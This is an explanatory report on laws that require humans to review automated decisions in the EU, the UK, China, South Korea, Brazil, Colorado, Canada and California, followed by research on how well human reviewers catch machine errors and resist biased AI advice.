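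The second person helps more if the two make different mistakes. If each steward wrongly confirms one false match in five and their errors are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 25. But if the same blurry photographs mislead both of them, they may both confirm almost one in five.

*Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), on human oversight, calls for rather little independence between the two people who confirm an identification. They may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. The check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it can be enough for the system to log both confirmations automatically. Such a log can prove that two people entered confirmations, but not that the second looked at the faces before learning what the first had decided.

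The requirement does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A practical argument for this exception is that a border post may have only one officer on duty at night. But a false match in these uses can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, which is more serious than the stadium spectator missing a game. The exception is not automatic, so the police also need two people unless a law treats the second check as disproportionate.

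Even if the exception applies, the law still requires some human involvement. When the police search recorded footage for a suspect, Article 26 prohibits them from taking any decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output" of the system. They also need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest, except when they are first trying to identify a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. The word "solely" again raises the question of how much the officer has to contribute.

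### Awareness without resistance

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Automation bias is the only bias the Act names. The Act requires providers only to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, not to resist it. A recruiter who knows about automation bias could still approve every ranking. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to notify people, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy.

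They also argue that the duty does not match the causes of automation bias. The design of the screen, which the provider controls, can contribute to it, but so can workload, tiredness, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions, most of which are up to the deployer. Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties, does not mention automation bias.

The duty would also be hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind and a single decision rarely proves that someone was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier adapt an example in which a provider promises that its hiring program will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The program picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. If a recruiter approves this shortlist, automation bias is one possible explanation. But the recruiter may also have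 considered the numbers and judged the selection fair, since with so few applicants, one more woman on the list would have made the rates equal. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could look for signs of inattention such as approvals only seconds apart.

Article 14 of the Act requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that changes nobody's behaviour should not be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier favour this reading. They also think courts should read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that the "training" and "support" a deployer provides must address automation bias as far as the deployer controls its causes. This interpretation makes the gap much smaller than the wording suggests. It is plausible, but until the CJEU adopts it, a company can also defend the reading that is cheaper to comply with.

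A stricter duty would also have risks. A provider told to reduce automation bias could encourage overseers to distrust the program, and they would then reject correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Psychologists have documented the opposite of automation bias, algorithm aversion, in which people trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's omission of algorithm aversion reflects a preference for human autonomy, even if it leads to some human error. But these errors also harm applicants. Ideally, the law should aim for accurate final decisions rather than a particular level of distrust, although accuracy is hard to measure when people disagree about who deserved the job.

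### The oversight standard

Technical standards could settle some of these questions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Companies do not have to use them, but once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. This presumption gives companies that are unsure what "effectively" means a strong incentive to follow the standard.

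The first of these standards for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers providers' quality management systems. It came out in July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced, and became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Human oversight has a separate standard, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards institute published as a draft in August.

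The draft standard's table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Testing goes further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness. Other clauses cover overloaded overseers, systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time, and limits on how much risk a provider may leave to the deployer's measures. For biometric identification, the draft covers the reviewers' independence and technical ways to prevent unreviewed matches from being used. These are the right subjects, and the standard's value will depend on how strict its requirements on them are.

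Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists and experiments as ways of checking oversight. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a company could pass even if its overseers missed every error. In an experiment, overseers use the system for a while and researchers count how many wrong outputs they catch. This measures whether oversight works, but it needs specialists, and the company may have to repeat it whenever the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results are unclear. They warn that without concrete, testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

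An experiment by the provider would also have limited reach. The software company might test its program on twenty well-rested recruiters and find that they catch most errors. That would be weak evidence about a supermarket chain that has one recruiter for 2,000 applications before Christmas. DIN describes the draft standard as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may have little effect on the chain's staffing. Laux and Ruschemeier would ideally have standards require deployers, too, to keep up with research on automation bias. The 2026 amendments added Article 26 to the list of provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Those guidelines could address workloads directly, though they would not bind courts.

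The public could comment on the oversight draft until 7 October 2026, according to DIN, but those comments may not change the first version. To speed up several delayed AI standards, the European standards bodies decided in 2025 that they could skip the final vote on a standard if its public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would then deal with the comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, any objection that its test for automation bias is too weak will have to wait until then.

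### The postponement of 2026

Legislators postponed the high-risk duties mainly because the standards were missing and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce those duties. They signed the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun to apply.

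Those duties, which cover hiring tools, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in products covered by Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. An earlier start would have forced companies to guess what effective oversight means and perhaps to rebuild their systems once the standard appeared. But the delay leaves job applicants and borrowers without the protection for longer, and Article 22 covers only some of them.

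An exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. The duties will not apply to a high-risk system that is already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation's recitals, the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, including units sold after the deadline. If the software company launches its hiring program in November 2027 and does not change the design, it can keep selling the program to private employers without meeting Article 14. The exemption has no end date for private employers, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Software changes often, so many programs will probably lose the exemption eventually, but companies and authorities are likely to disagree about which changes are significant.

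The regulation also weakened a general duty to educate staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support this knowledge but do not have to guarantee a particular level of it. Article 26 is unaffected, so the supermarket chain will still have to assign oversight to recruiters with the necessary training.

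### Human decisions on platform workers' accounts

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, goes further than the AI Act in protecting people who find work through apps such as Uber, including the self-employed. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that harms the worker as much. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

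A person must make the decision before a suspension takes effect, so a platform cannot comply by letting its software suspend drivers while an employee watches. It also cannot rely on the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR by arguing that automation was necessary for the contract or that the driver consented. The drawback is that a platform that wants to suspend a dangerous driver at three in the morning needs someone on duty to decide. The drafters evidently accepted this because a suspension can cut off someone's income.

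The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee the software, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these people for overriding decisions. Article 26 of the AI Act has no such protection. A recruiter at the supermarket chain may have the formal authority to overrule the program and still worry about what the manager will think of them for doing it every day.

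A platform could still make the argument that Uber made about its reviewers in Kraków, because the directive requires a human being to "take" the decision but does not define how closely that person must examine the case. The directive does make a token review harder to hide, because a platform must give the worker written reasons for suspending or terminating an account, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. Most of the drivers in the 2023 Amsterdam case had received no such reasons.

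Pay and the allocation of jobs remain largely outside the rule. Software may set a driver's fares and choose who gets each ride, but the platform must supervise it, evaluate its effects at least every two years and explain individual decisions on request. The directive does not cover workers outside the platform economy. If a warehouse uses software to recommend whom to dismiss, its employees must rely on national employment law, on Article 22 and, from December 2027, on the people their employer assigns to oversee the software under Article 26.

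## Human-decision rules outside the European Union

Outside the European Union, laws on automated decisions about people differ in what they require of a human. Britain, China and South Korea generally let software decide, as long as people can object. Brazil and Colorado give people a right to have a decision reviewed, although in Brazil the reviewer can be another program. Canada's federal government requires a human decision only when the stakes are high. In several American states, only a doctor can decide to deny medical care. California's privacy rules apply only when software replaces human judgement, so a company can avoid them by involving a person.

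### Software may decide, with safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. They took full effect on 5 February 2026. A British bank can now refuse a loan by computer without showing that automation was necessary for a contract, that a law authorised it or that the applicant consented. It must still tell applicants about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, described this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The European Commission's 2025 proposal would have changed less, keeping the three exceptions.

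The old prohibition still applies mainly to sensitive data. A computer may use such data to make a significant decision by itself only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or law provides a basis and there is a substantial public interest.

Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This puts into statute roughly what the EU's data protection authorities had written only in guidelines. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to make the test stricter or looser, for example by deciding whether an employer's brief glance at a decision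 counts as a review.

The intelligence services face a much looser test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An analyst who approves every output without reading it has had that opportunity, so even token review takes a decision outside the rule.

For everyone else, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft on automated decision-making (ADM) published for consultation on 31 March, explains what a reviewer should do. Its criteria largely match those in the EU guidelines. The reviewer should assess every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system does not count as involvement either, because the designer never considers a particular person's case. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines were less strict on this point.

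This standard is hard to meet in hiring. When the ICO examined employers' use of automated recruitment tools, most employers told it that the tools only supported human decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a typical case in which software rates candidates red, amber or green, and the hiring manager has been taught to review all of them. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button. A single hiring round may therefore combine human decisions to accept candidates with automated decisions to reject others.

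This employer can lawfully have someone properly consider every candidate, or let software reject some of them and give those people the safeguards. It could also merely appear to comply, by keeping its training manual and the manager who merely clicks, or by hiding a link to an appeal form at the bottom of the rejection email. The British reform reduces the temptation to employ a token reviewer, because an employer no longer needs one to make automation lawful. But the employer can still avoid providing the safeguards by pretending that a manager decided.

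EPIC, an American privacy group, feared that the British guidance would leave a massive loophole for people who act solely on a machine's conclusion. The ICO's draft closes that loophole in principle by treating such decisions as automated, but finding them is harder. In 2024 only 1% of British businesses that handled digital personal data reported making automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The ICO suggested that the true figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement, and noted that organisations often label their systems "decision support". Its recruitment findings give reason to doubt that explanation, because employers used the same label for decisions that software was making alone. The ICO responded to those findings by setting out what it expects employers to change. It also plans a statutory code of practice,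 according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

China's Personal Information Protection Law has applied since November 2021. Under Article 24, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major impact on their rights and interests, and can refuse a decision made "solely" by automated means. The article has no exception for contracts or consent, so on its face the right is broader than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. But the article does not specify what must follow a refusal. A lender presumably has to involve an employee, but the article does not require that employee to look at new evidence or have the authority to approve the loan, so the lender could comply on paper by having someone re-enter the automated result.

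Article 24 also prohibits unreasonable price discrimination, which Chinese regulators have shown more interest in. A campaign they began in November 2024 dealt with personalised prices, addictive feeds and the deadlines delivery platforms set for riders, rather than individual refusals.

South Korea amended its Personal Information Protection Act in 2023, and the new Article 37-2 took effect in March 2024. People can refuse a decision by a "completely automated" system if it significantly affects their rights or duties. The organisation must then either not apply the decision or have a human process the case again, unless it has a legitimate reason not to. The Korean law states the effect of a refusal more clearly than the Chinese law does. However, if the decision is based on consent, a law or a contract, people can only ask for an explanation or a review. The limit to "completely" automated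 systems also gives employers a reason to add a person. Under the Korean regulator's guidance, the article applies when an AI interview alone determines whether an applicant passes or fails, but not when a hiring committee actually decides and uses the AI's results for reference.

### A right to have a decision reviewed

Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law, passed in August 2018, gave people the right to request review "by a natural person" of decisions based solely on automated processing. (A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company.) In December, days before he left office, President Michel Temer deleted those words by decree. Congress then restored a softer version, under which a human would have done the review but the data protection authority would have set the details, taking into account an organisation's size and how much data it processed.

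President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed this version in July 2019. His veto message argued that requiring human review of every such decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. It said the requirement would also interfere with credit risk analysis, reduce the supply of credit and even affect inflation and monetary policy. The central bank and other institutions supported the veto, and Congress did not override it.

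The veto message exaggerated the burden. The vetoed text required review only for people who asked for it. Suppose a digital bank refuses a million applications a year, 2% of the applicants ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour. That is 10,000 hours of work, or about six full-time employees, which a bank of that size can afford. A start-up with four employees and the same software would have a better complaint, but the vetoed text allowed the authority to relax the requirement for small companies.

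Article 20 now gives a right to "review" without specifying who or what performs it. A Brazilian bank must accept requests for review and, if asked, provide clear information about its criteria, subject to trade secrecy. It could formally comply by rerunning the same program on the same data and reporting that the review had confirmed its refusal of credit, though a second run is useful only if the data or the program has changed.

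In 2024 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice held that Article 20 covered a ride-hailing platform's removal of a driver, so removed drivers can ask for a review. But the driver lost his case, and the court accepted that a platform may suspend someone immediately for serious misconduct and review the decision afterwards. In December 2024 the Brazilian Senate tried to restore human review by approving an AI bill that would create a right to it for high-risk systems. The bill then went to the lower house.

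Colorado, by contrast, wrote a detailed definition of human review into its law. Its first attempt, the Colorado AI Act of 2024, would have let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible, but it never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and after a federal lawsuit the state's attorney general promised not to enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

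The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the reviewer to have the authority to override the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, have training for the task and understand the main factors behind the output. It also requires a reviewer who "does not default to the system output", which goes further than the EU AI Act's provision on awareness of automation bias.

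The right also covers decisions that people make with a computer's help, provided the output "materially influences" the result. An organisation therefore cannot avoid the law just by putting a person in the process. It can still avoid offering review in some cases, because the law requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft dated 11 August, illustrates human review with the example of a landlord. Software predicts that a tenant is unlikely to pay her rent, partly because of past violations of her rental agreement, and the landlord decides not to renew her lease. Her record omits that she was not at fault for some of the violations. The software would still lack that information if it ran again, so a person has to read her evidence.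 Under the draft, the landlord would need a trained reviewer who, whenever feasible, had not made the original decision. Managers could not steer or punish the reviewer, and no automated tool could assist. The landlord would have 45 days to give the tenant an answer with reasons specific to her evidence. Because she could lose her home, the draft presumes that the review is commercially reasonable.

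Another example in the same draft shows how little a review could involve. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer confirms the refusal after checking only that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. The reviewer does not make a second judgement about the customer. A landlord could try to limit reviews for tenants in the same way by describing every complaint as a question of whether the software had malfunctioned.

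The department published a revised draft on 6 October, and businesses objected to its test for when software has influenced a decision. The draft presumes that the software's output had a material influence if it agrees with the final decision, though the organisation can rebut this by showing, for example, that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalises accuracy. He has a point, because even a careful reviewer will usually agree with accurate software. But only the organisation knows how its reviewer reached the decision, so it is reasonable to ask it for the evidence. Consumer groups, including EPIC, wanted stronger rules.

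The attorney general must adopt the final rules by 1 January 2027. Consumers cannot sue under the law, so only the attorney general will be able to enforce these rights. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, so a landlord whose reviewer is merely careless is unlikely to face enforcement for now.

### A human decision when the stakes are high

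Canada's Treasury Board issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. It binds most federal departments but not private companies, and it covers technology that either assists or replaces officials. Before using such a system, a department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. These range from level I, for decisions with little or no impact and brief, reversible effects, to level IV, for decisions with very high impact and irreversible effects.

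Software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but at levels III and IV "the final decision must be made by a human". This resembles the proportionate approach that the European Commission favoured in 1992, and it concentrates officials' time where mistakes do the most harm. Its weakness is that the department fills in the questionnaire itself.

Under the directive's scoring, a system that scores between 51% and 75% for impact is at level III. But if the department earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions, such as consulting experts and documenting its tests, it may deduct 15% from the impact score. A system with a score of 58% would then drop to about 49%, which puts it at level II, where no human has to make the final decision. Although rewarding precautions is sensible in general, here it allows good paperwork to replace the human decision that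 the directive would otherwise require.

Visitor visas show what the directive can mean in practice. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort applications and to find some routine applicants eligible. Officers handle the other applications, and only an officer can refuse one. A department that wanted software to issue refusals at level III would instead have to hire enough officers to decide those cases. It could comply on paper by giving each officer a long list of recommended refusals and a template for the reasons.

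A court might not object to that. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that the decision had been made by Chinook, a program officers use to process applications. The Federal Court found on the evidence that a visa officer had made it. The judge added that the test was whether the decision was reasonable, whether or not AI had played a part. That may be a good test for a single refusal, but it gives departments little reason to fear a challenge to how closely their officers read the files. The directive is an internal government policy and carries no fines.

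### Decisions reserved for doctors

Health insurers often decide in advance whether to pay for a treatment, and they commonly refuse because they judge it not medically necessary. California passed Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. Under the Act, a decision about medical necessity "shall be made only by a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional". This person must be competent in the clinical issues and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software may not deny, delay or modify care based even partly on medical necessity.

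California had already reserved such denials for doctors and other qualified professionals before insurers had today's AI. The new law made clear that software could not take their place. It is also more specific about the human's role than the other rules are, because judging whether a patient needs surgery requires clinical knowledge, while any trained employee might review a credit score.

An insurer's software might turn down requests for back surgery when the patient has not tried physiotherapy for six weeks. Under the California law, the insurer may let the software approve requests, but it must now send every proposed denial to a qualified clinician, who might learn from the file that a spinal injury prevents the patient from doing physiotherapy. To appear to comply, the insurer could send the clinician batches of denials with the reasons already written, as doctors at the insurer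 Cigna reportedly signed off on denials without opening patients' files. This would break the law, because the clinician has to consider each patient's circumstances. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, and a signature does not show whether the clinician read the file.

Other states followed in 2025 with different wording:

- In Nebraska, an algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for denying care on grounds of medical necessity.
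- Texas prohibits the firms that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly".
- Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and to exercise "independent medical judgment".
- Maryland, like California, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care.

A Nebraska insurer can rely heavily on an algorithm as long as a doctor contributes something, while a Texas insurer must keep the algorithm out of the denial altogether or argue that it only sorted the files. The French Parliament drew the same distinction in 1978 between officials and courts. Arizona's wording is probably the most useful, because it describes what the doctor must do instead of how much the computer may do.

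These laws mostly do not protect workers whose employer pays their medical bills directly and hires an insurer only to administer the plan. Federal law largely shields such plans from state insurance rules, and they cover most American workers who get health insurance through their jobs. When the same insurer denies two patients the same operation, they may therefore have different rights to a doctor's decision.

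### Rules for software that replaces people

California's privacy regulations of 2025 cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in fields such as employment, housing and lending. The rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, so they have not yet been enforced. They cover only businesses of a certain size, for instance those with annual revenue above about $28 million (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A covered business must notify people before it uses the technology, explain on request how the system processed their information, and usually let them opt out or appeal to a human.

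None of this applies if a human is involved in the decision. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the regulation's test for such a person, who must:

- "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision";
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The rule was once broader. Earlier drafts also covered technology that substantially helped a human to decide. In February 2025 the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), argued that the privacy agency was exceeding its powers and that people should be able to opt out only of significant decisions made without human involvement. The agency narrowed its definition that May after wide criticism, and the result is close to what CalChamber had asked for. Some commenters still found it too broad, but the agency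 disagreed, as the CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* records. (The CPPA is the California Privacy Protection Agency.)

Suppose a large retailer uses software to choose which warehouse workers to dismiss. To stay outside the rules, it must have a manager who understands the software's scores, examines each worker's record and can keep someone the software would dismiss. The National Law Review expects this work to fall on relatively senior people, whose time is expensive. The retailer could save money by giving a junior manager a training certificate, written authority and a "reviewed" button, but that would not meet the test, because the manager has to analyse the information. By claiming that a human was involved, however, the retailer could also avoid notifying the workers. They might never learn that software had chosen them, so they would have no reason to complain.

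If the retailer accepts that its software makes the decision, it can provide a human appeal instead of an opt-out, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Lowenstein Sandler notes that the appeal reviewer must understand the output and be able to change the decision. In hiring, according to Zweifel-Keegan, an employer need not offer either an opt-out or an appeal when it uses the software solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, provided the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Under this exception, software can reject a Californian job applicant without a human considering the application before or after the decision.

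A retailer with warehouses in California and Colorado will have to follow both states' rules from January. If a manager carefully considers every dismissal, California's rules do not apply to the warehouse there. In Colorado, a worker dismissed in the same way may still be entitled to an explanation and a second review, because the software's score influenced the decision. The law firm ZwillGen thinks the retailer might avoid these obligations if the manager reviews every output and the data behind it and applies independent judgement, but this would depend on how the manager works in practice.

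## How well human reviewers catch machine errors

Most of the laws described so far depend on a person noticing when a computer is wrong. Researchers have tested doctors, recruiters, police officers and civil servants on this, and a few organisations have recorded what their own reviewers did. Simple arithmetic explains much of why some reviewers improved on a good machine, others made its decisions worse, and others changed almost nothing.

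### The arithmetic of review

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about loans and gets 10% of them wrong. A reviewer then looks at every decision and may reverse it. Because there are only two possible answers, each reversal either corrects an error or creates one.

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. If a human reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reverses 5% of the right ones, the reviewer fixes 30 errors but introduces 45 new ones. The total rises from 100 errors to 115, and accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%.

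The general rule needs three rates. The machine errs at rate e, the reviewer corrects a share d of its errors, and the reviewer wrongly reverses a share f of its correct outputs. Review raises accuracy only if

d × e > f × (1 − e)

The left side is the share of all decisions that the reviewer fixes, and the right side is the share that they spoil. A more accurate machine leaves the reviewer less room for mistakes, because it produces fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to spoil. For a reviewer who catches 30% of errors, the limits are:

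| Machine's error rate (e) | Errors fixed per 1,000 decisions | Review helps only if f is below |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | 12.9% |
| 10% | 30 | 3.3% |
| 2% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 0.15% |

If a machine errs 2% of the time and a reviewer corrects 30% of those errors, the reviewer has to leave more than 99% of the machine's correct decisions alone to avoid lowering accuracy. If the reviewer reversed 5% of the correct decisions, accuracy would fall from 98% to 93.7%.

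A reviewer who ignores the machine and decides every case afresh may be less accurate than the machine. If a loan officer working alone is right 85% of the time and the machine is right 90% of the time, the final decisions will be only 85% accurate. To do better than the machine, the officer has to know when to disagree with it.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but often they are not. In the first example, review would still be worthwhile if each error the reviewer fixed would have done over 1.5 times as much harm as each error they introduced. A hospital might accept 45 unnecessary follow-up tests to find 30 missed cancers.

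### Doctors with AI advice

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI in Swedish breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists would read the images and helped them spot cancers.

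Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the extra detections did not come with a higher rate of false alarms. Between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, doctors found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial met its main aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse on this measure. The radiologists using AI also had less reading to do.

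The trial's result is good evidence that people working with AI can do better than people working without it, but it does not show that the radiologists were good at catching the software's errors, because the trial did not compare them with the software working alone. Part of the benefit may have come from assigning a second radiologist to the mammograms that most needed one. A radiologist still read every examination, and the software determined only how much human attention each one received.

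Flawed AI advice can also make doctors' diagnoses less accurate. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in which half of 44 physicians received error-free recommendations from a language model and the other half received flawed ones. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% with the error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice also made physicians less likely to put the right diagnosis first. These effects occurred even though all the physicians had training in AI.

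The paper attributes the whole gap to automation bias, which may overstate the bias. Physicians given flawed advice also lacked the help of correct advice, so they may have made some of the same errors with no advice at all. Separating the two effects would require a group with no AI advice.

In a study published in 2023, researchers at Peking University Third Hospital asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look at 200 knee scans and decide whether a ligament had ruptured. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with AI advice and once without, at least 14 days apart. Half started with the AI. The researchers compared the answers with what surgeons later found or, for patients who had no surgery, with the judgement of three senior specialists.

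The clinicians were right 87.2% of the time without AI and 96.4% of the time with it. But in 132 of the 8,000 readings, a clinician who had been right without AI gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice from it. These cases made up almost half of the 290 mistakes clinicians made with AI. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

The study's figures also let us calculate d and f. The AI was wrong in about 9.1% of readings. When it was wrong, clinicians reached the right answer about 67% of the time, and when it was right, they reached a wrong answer only about 0.7% of the time. They therefore corrected about 61 errors per 1,000 readings and introduced about six. This raised accuracy from 90.9% for the AI alone to 96.4% for the AI and clinician together.

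Human review was still very valuable in this study, even though automation bias was common. Automation bias lowers d but does not necessarily bring it close to zero. The conditions were favourable, though, because the clinicians knew their subject, had a single question to answer, could see the same scan as the AI and had no patients waiting. Two of the researchers also worked for the company behind the AI, which gave them an interest in a good result.

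With the AI's help, sports medicine experts improved only from 96.5% to 98.2%, while orthopaedic specialists with no sports medicine training improved from 79.0% to 95.5%. The specialists who most needed the AI's help were also the least able to tell when it was wrong, which makes it hard for an employer to choose a reviewer.

Checking a document may be harder than checking a scan. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, tested an AI tool that drafted summaries of 100 hospital stays. According to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of those written by physicians, but senior doctors found more errors in the AI's drafts. Judging quality by how little editing was done would therefore have favored the AI's drafts despite their additional errors.

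The medical research is inconclusive. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of AI tools for clinicians and found that the tools sometimes improve decisions and sometimes do not, often for unclear reasons.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Errors are harder to define in hiring than in medicine, so researchers have studied whether people resist discriminatory advice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest such experiments in 2023, asking 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

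The applicants were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to return. Each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The recruiters earned more if they picked people who were good at sums, and the bankers earned more if they picked people who returned more money.

About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

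Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the preference for Germans, while the generic AI turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. A warning and a human overseer, the two protections that companies are most likely to offer, did not stop the AI's discrimination from affecting the outcome.

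This happened even though participants often ignored the AI. When it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to trust algorithms, rather than automation bias. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. That comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage, because the AI had learned from the same 528 people whose performance it predicted.

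The experiment shows that people who often disagree with a machine can still be influenced by its bias. Participants overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, so they could reject good advice about one applicant and still let the AI's bias affect their choice of another. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

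HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people followed biased advice much more closely. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, hinted at each candidate's race. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was. Participants' choices shifted towards the groups it favoured.

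These participants may have deferred more than the European professionals did because of how the study was set up. Four of the five candidates had equal credentials, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a weaker candidate. The result is relevant to real hiring, where a recruiter may also face a pile of similar CVs, but it only shows how people act when they have little besides the advice to go on. They may act differently when the evidence contradicts it.

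Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested that second situation in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants received a prediction that a teacher would perform badly or well, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

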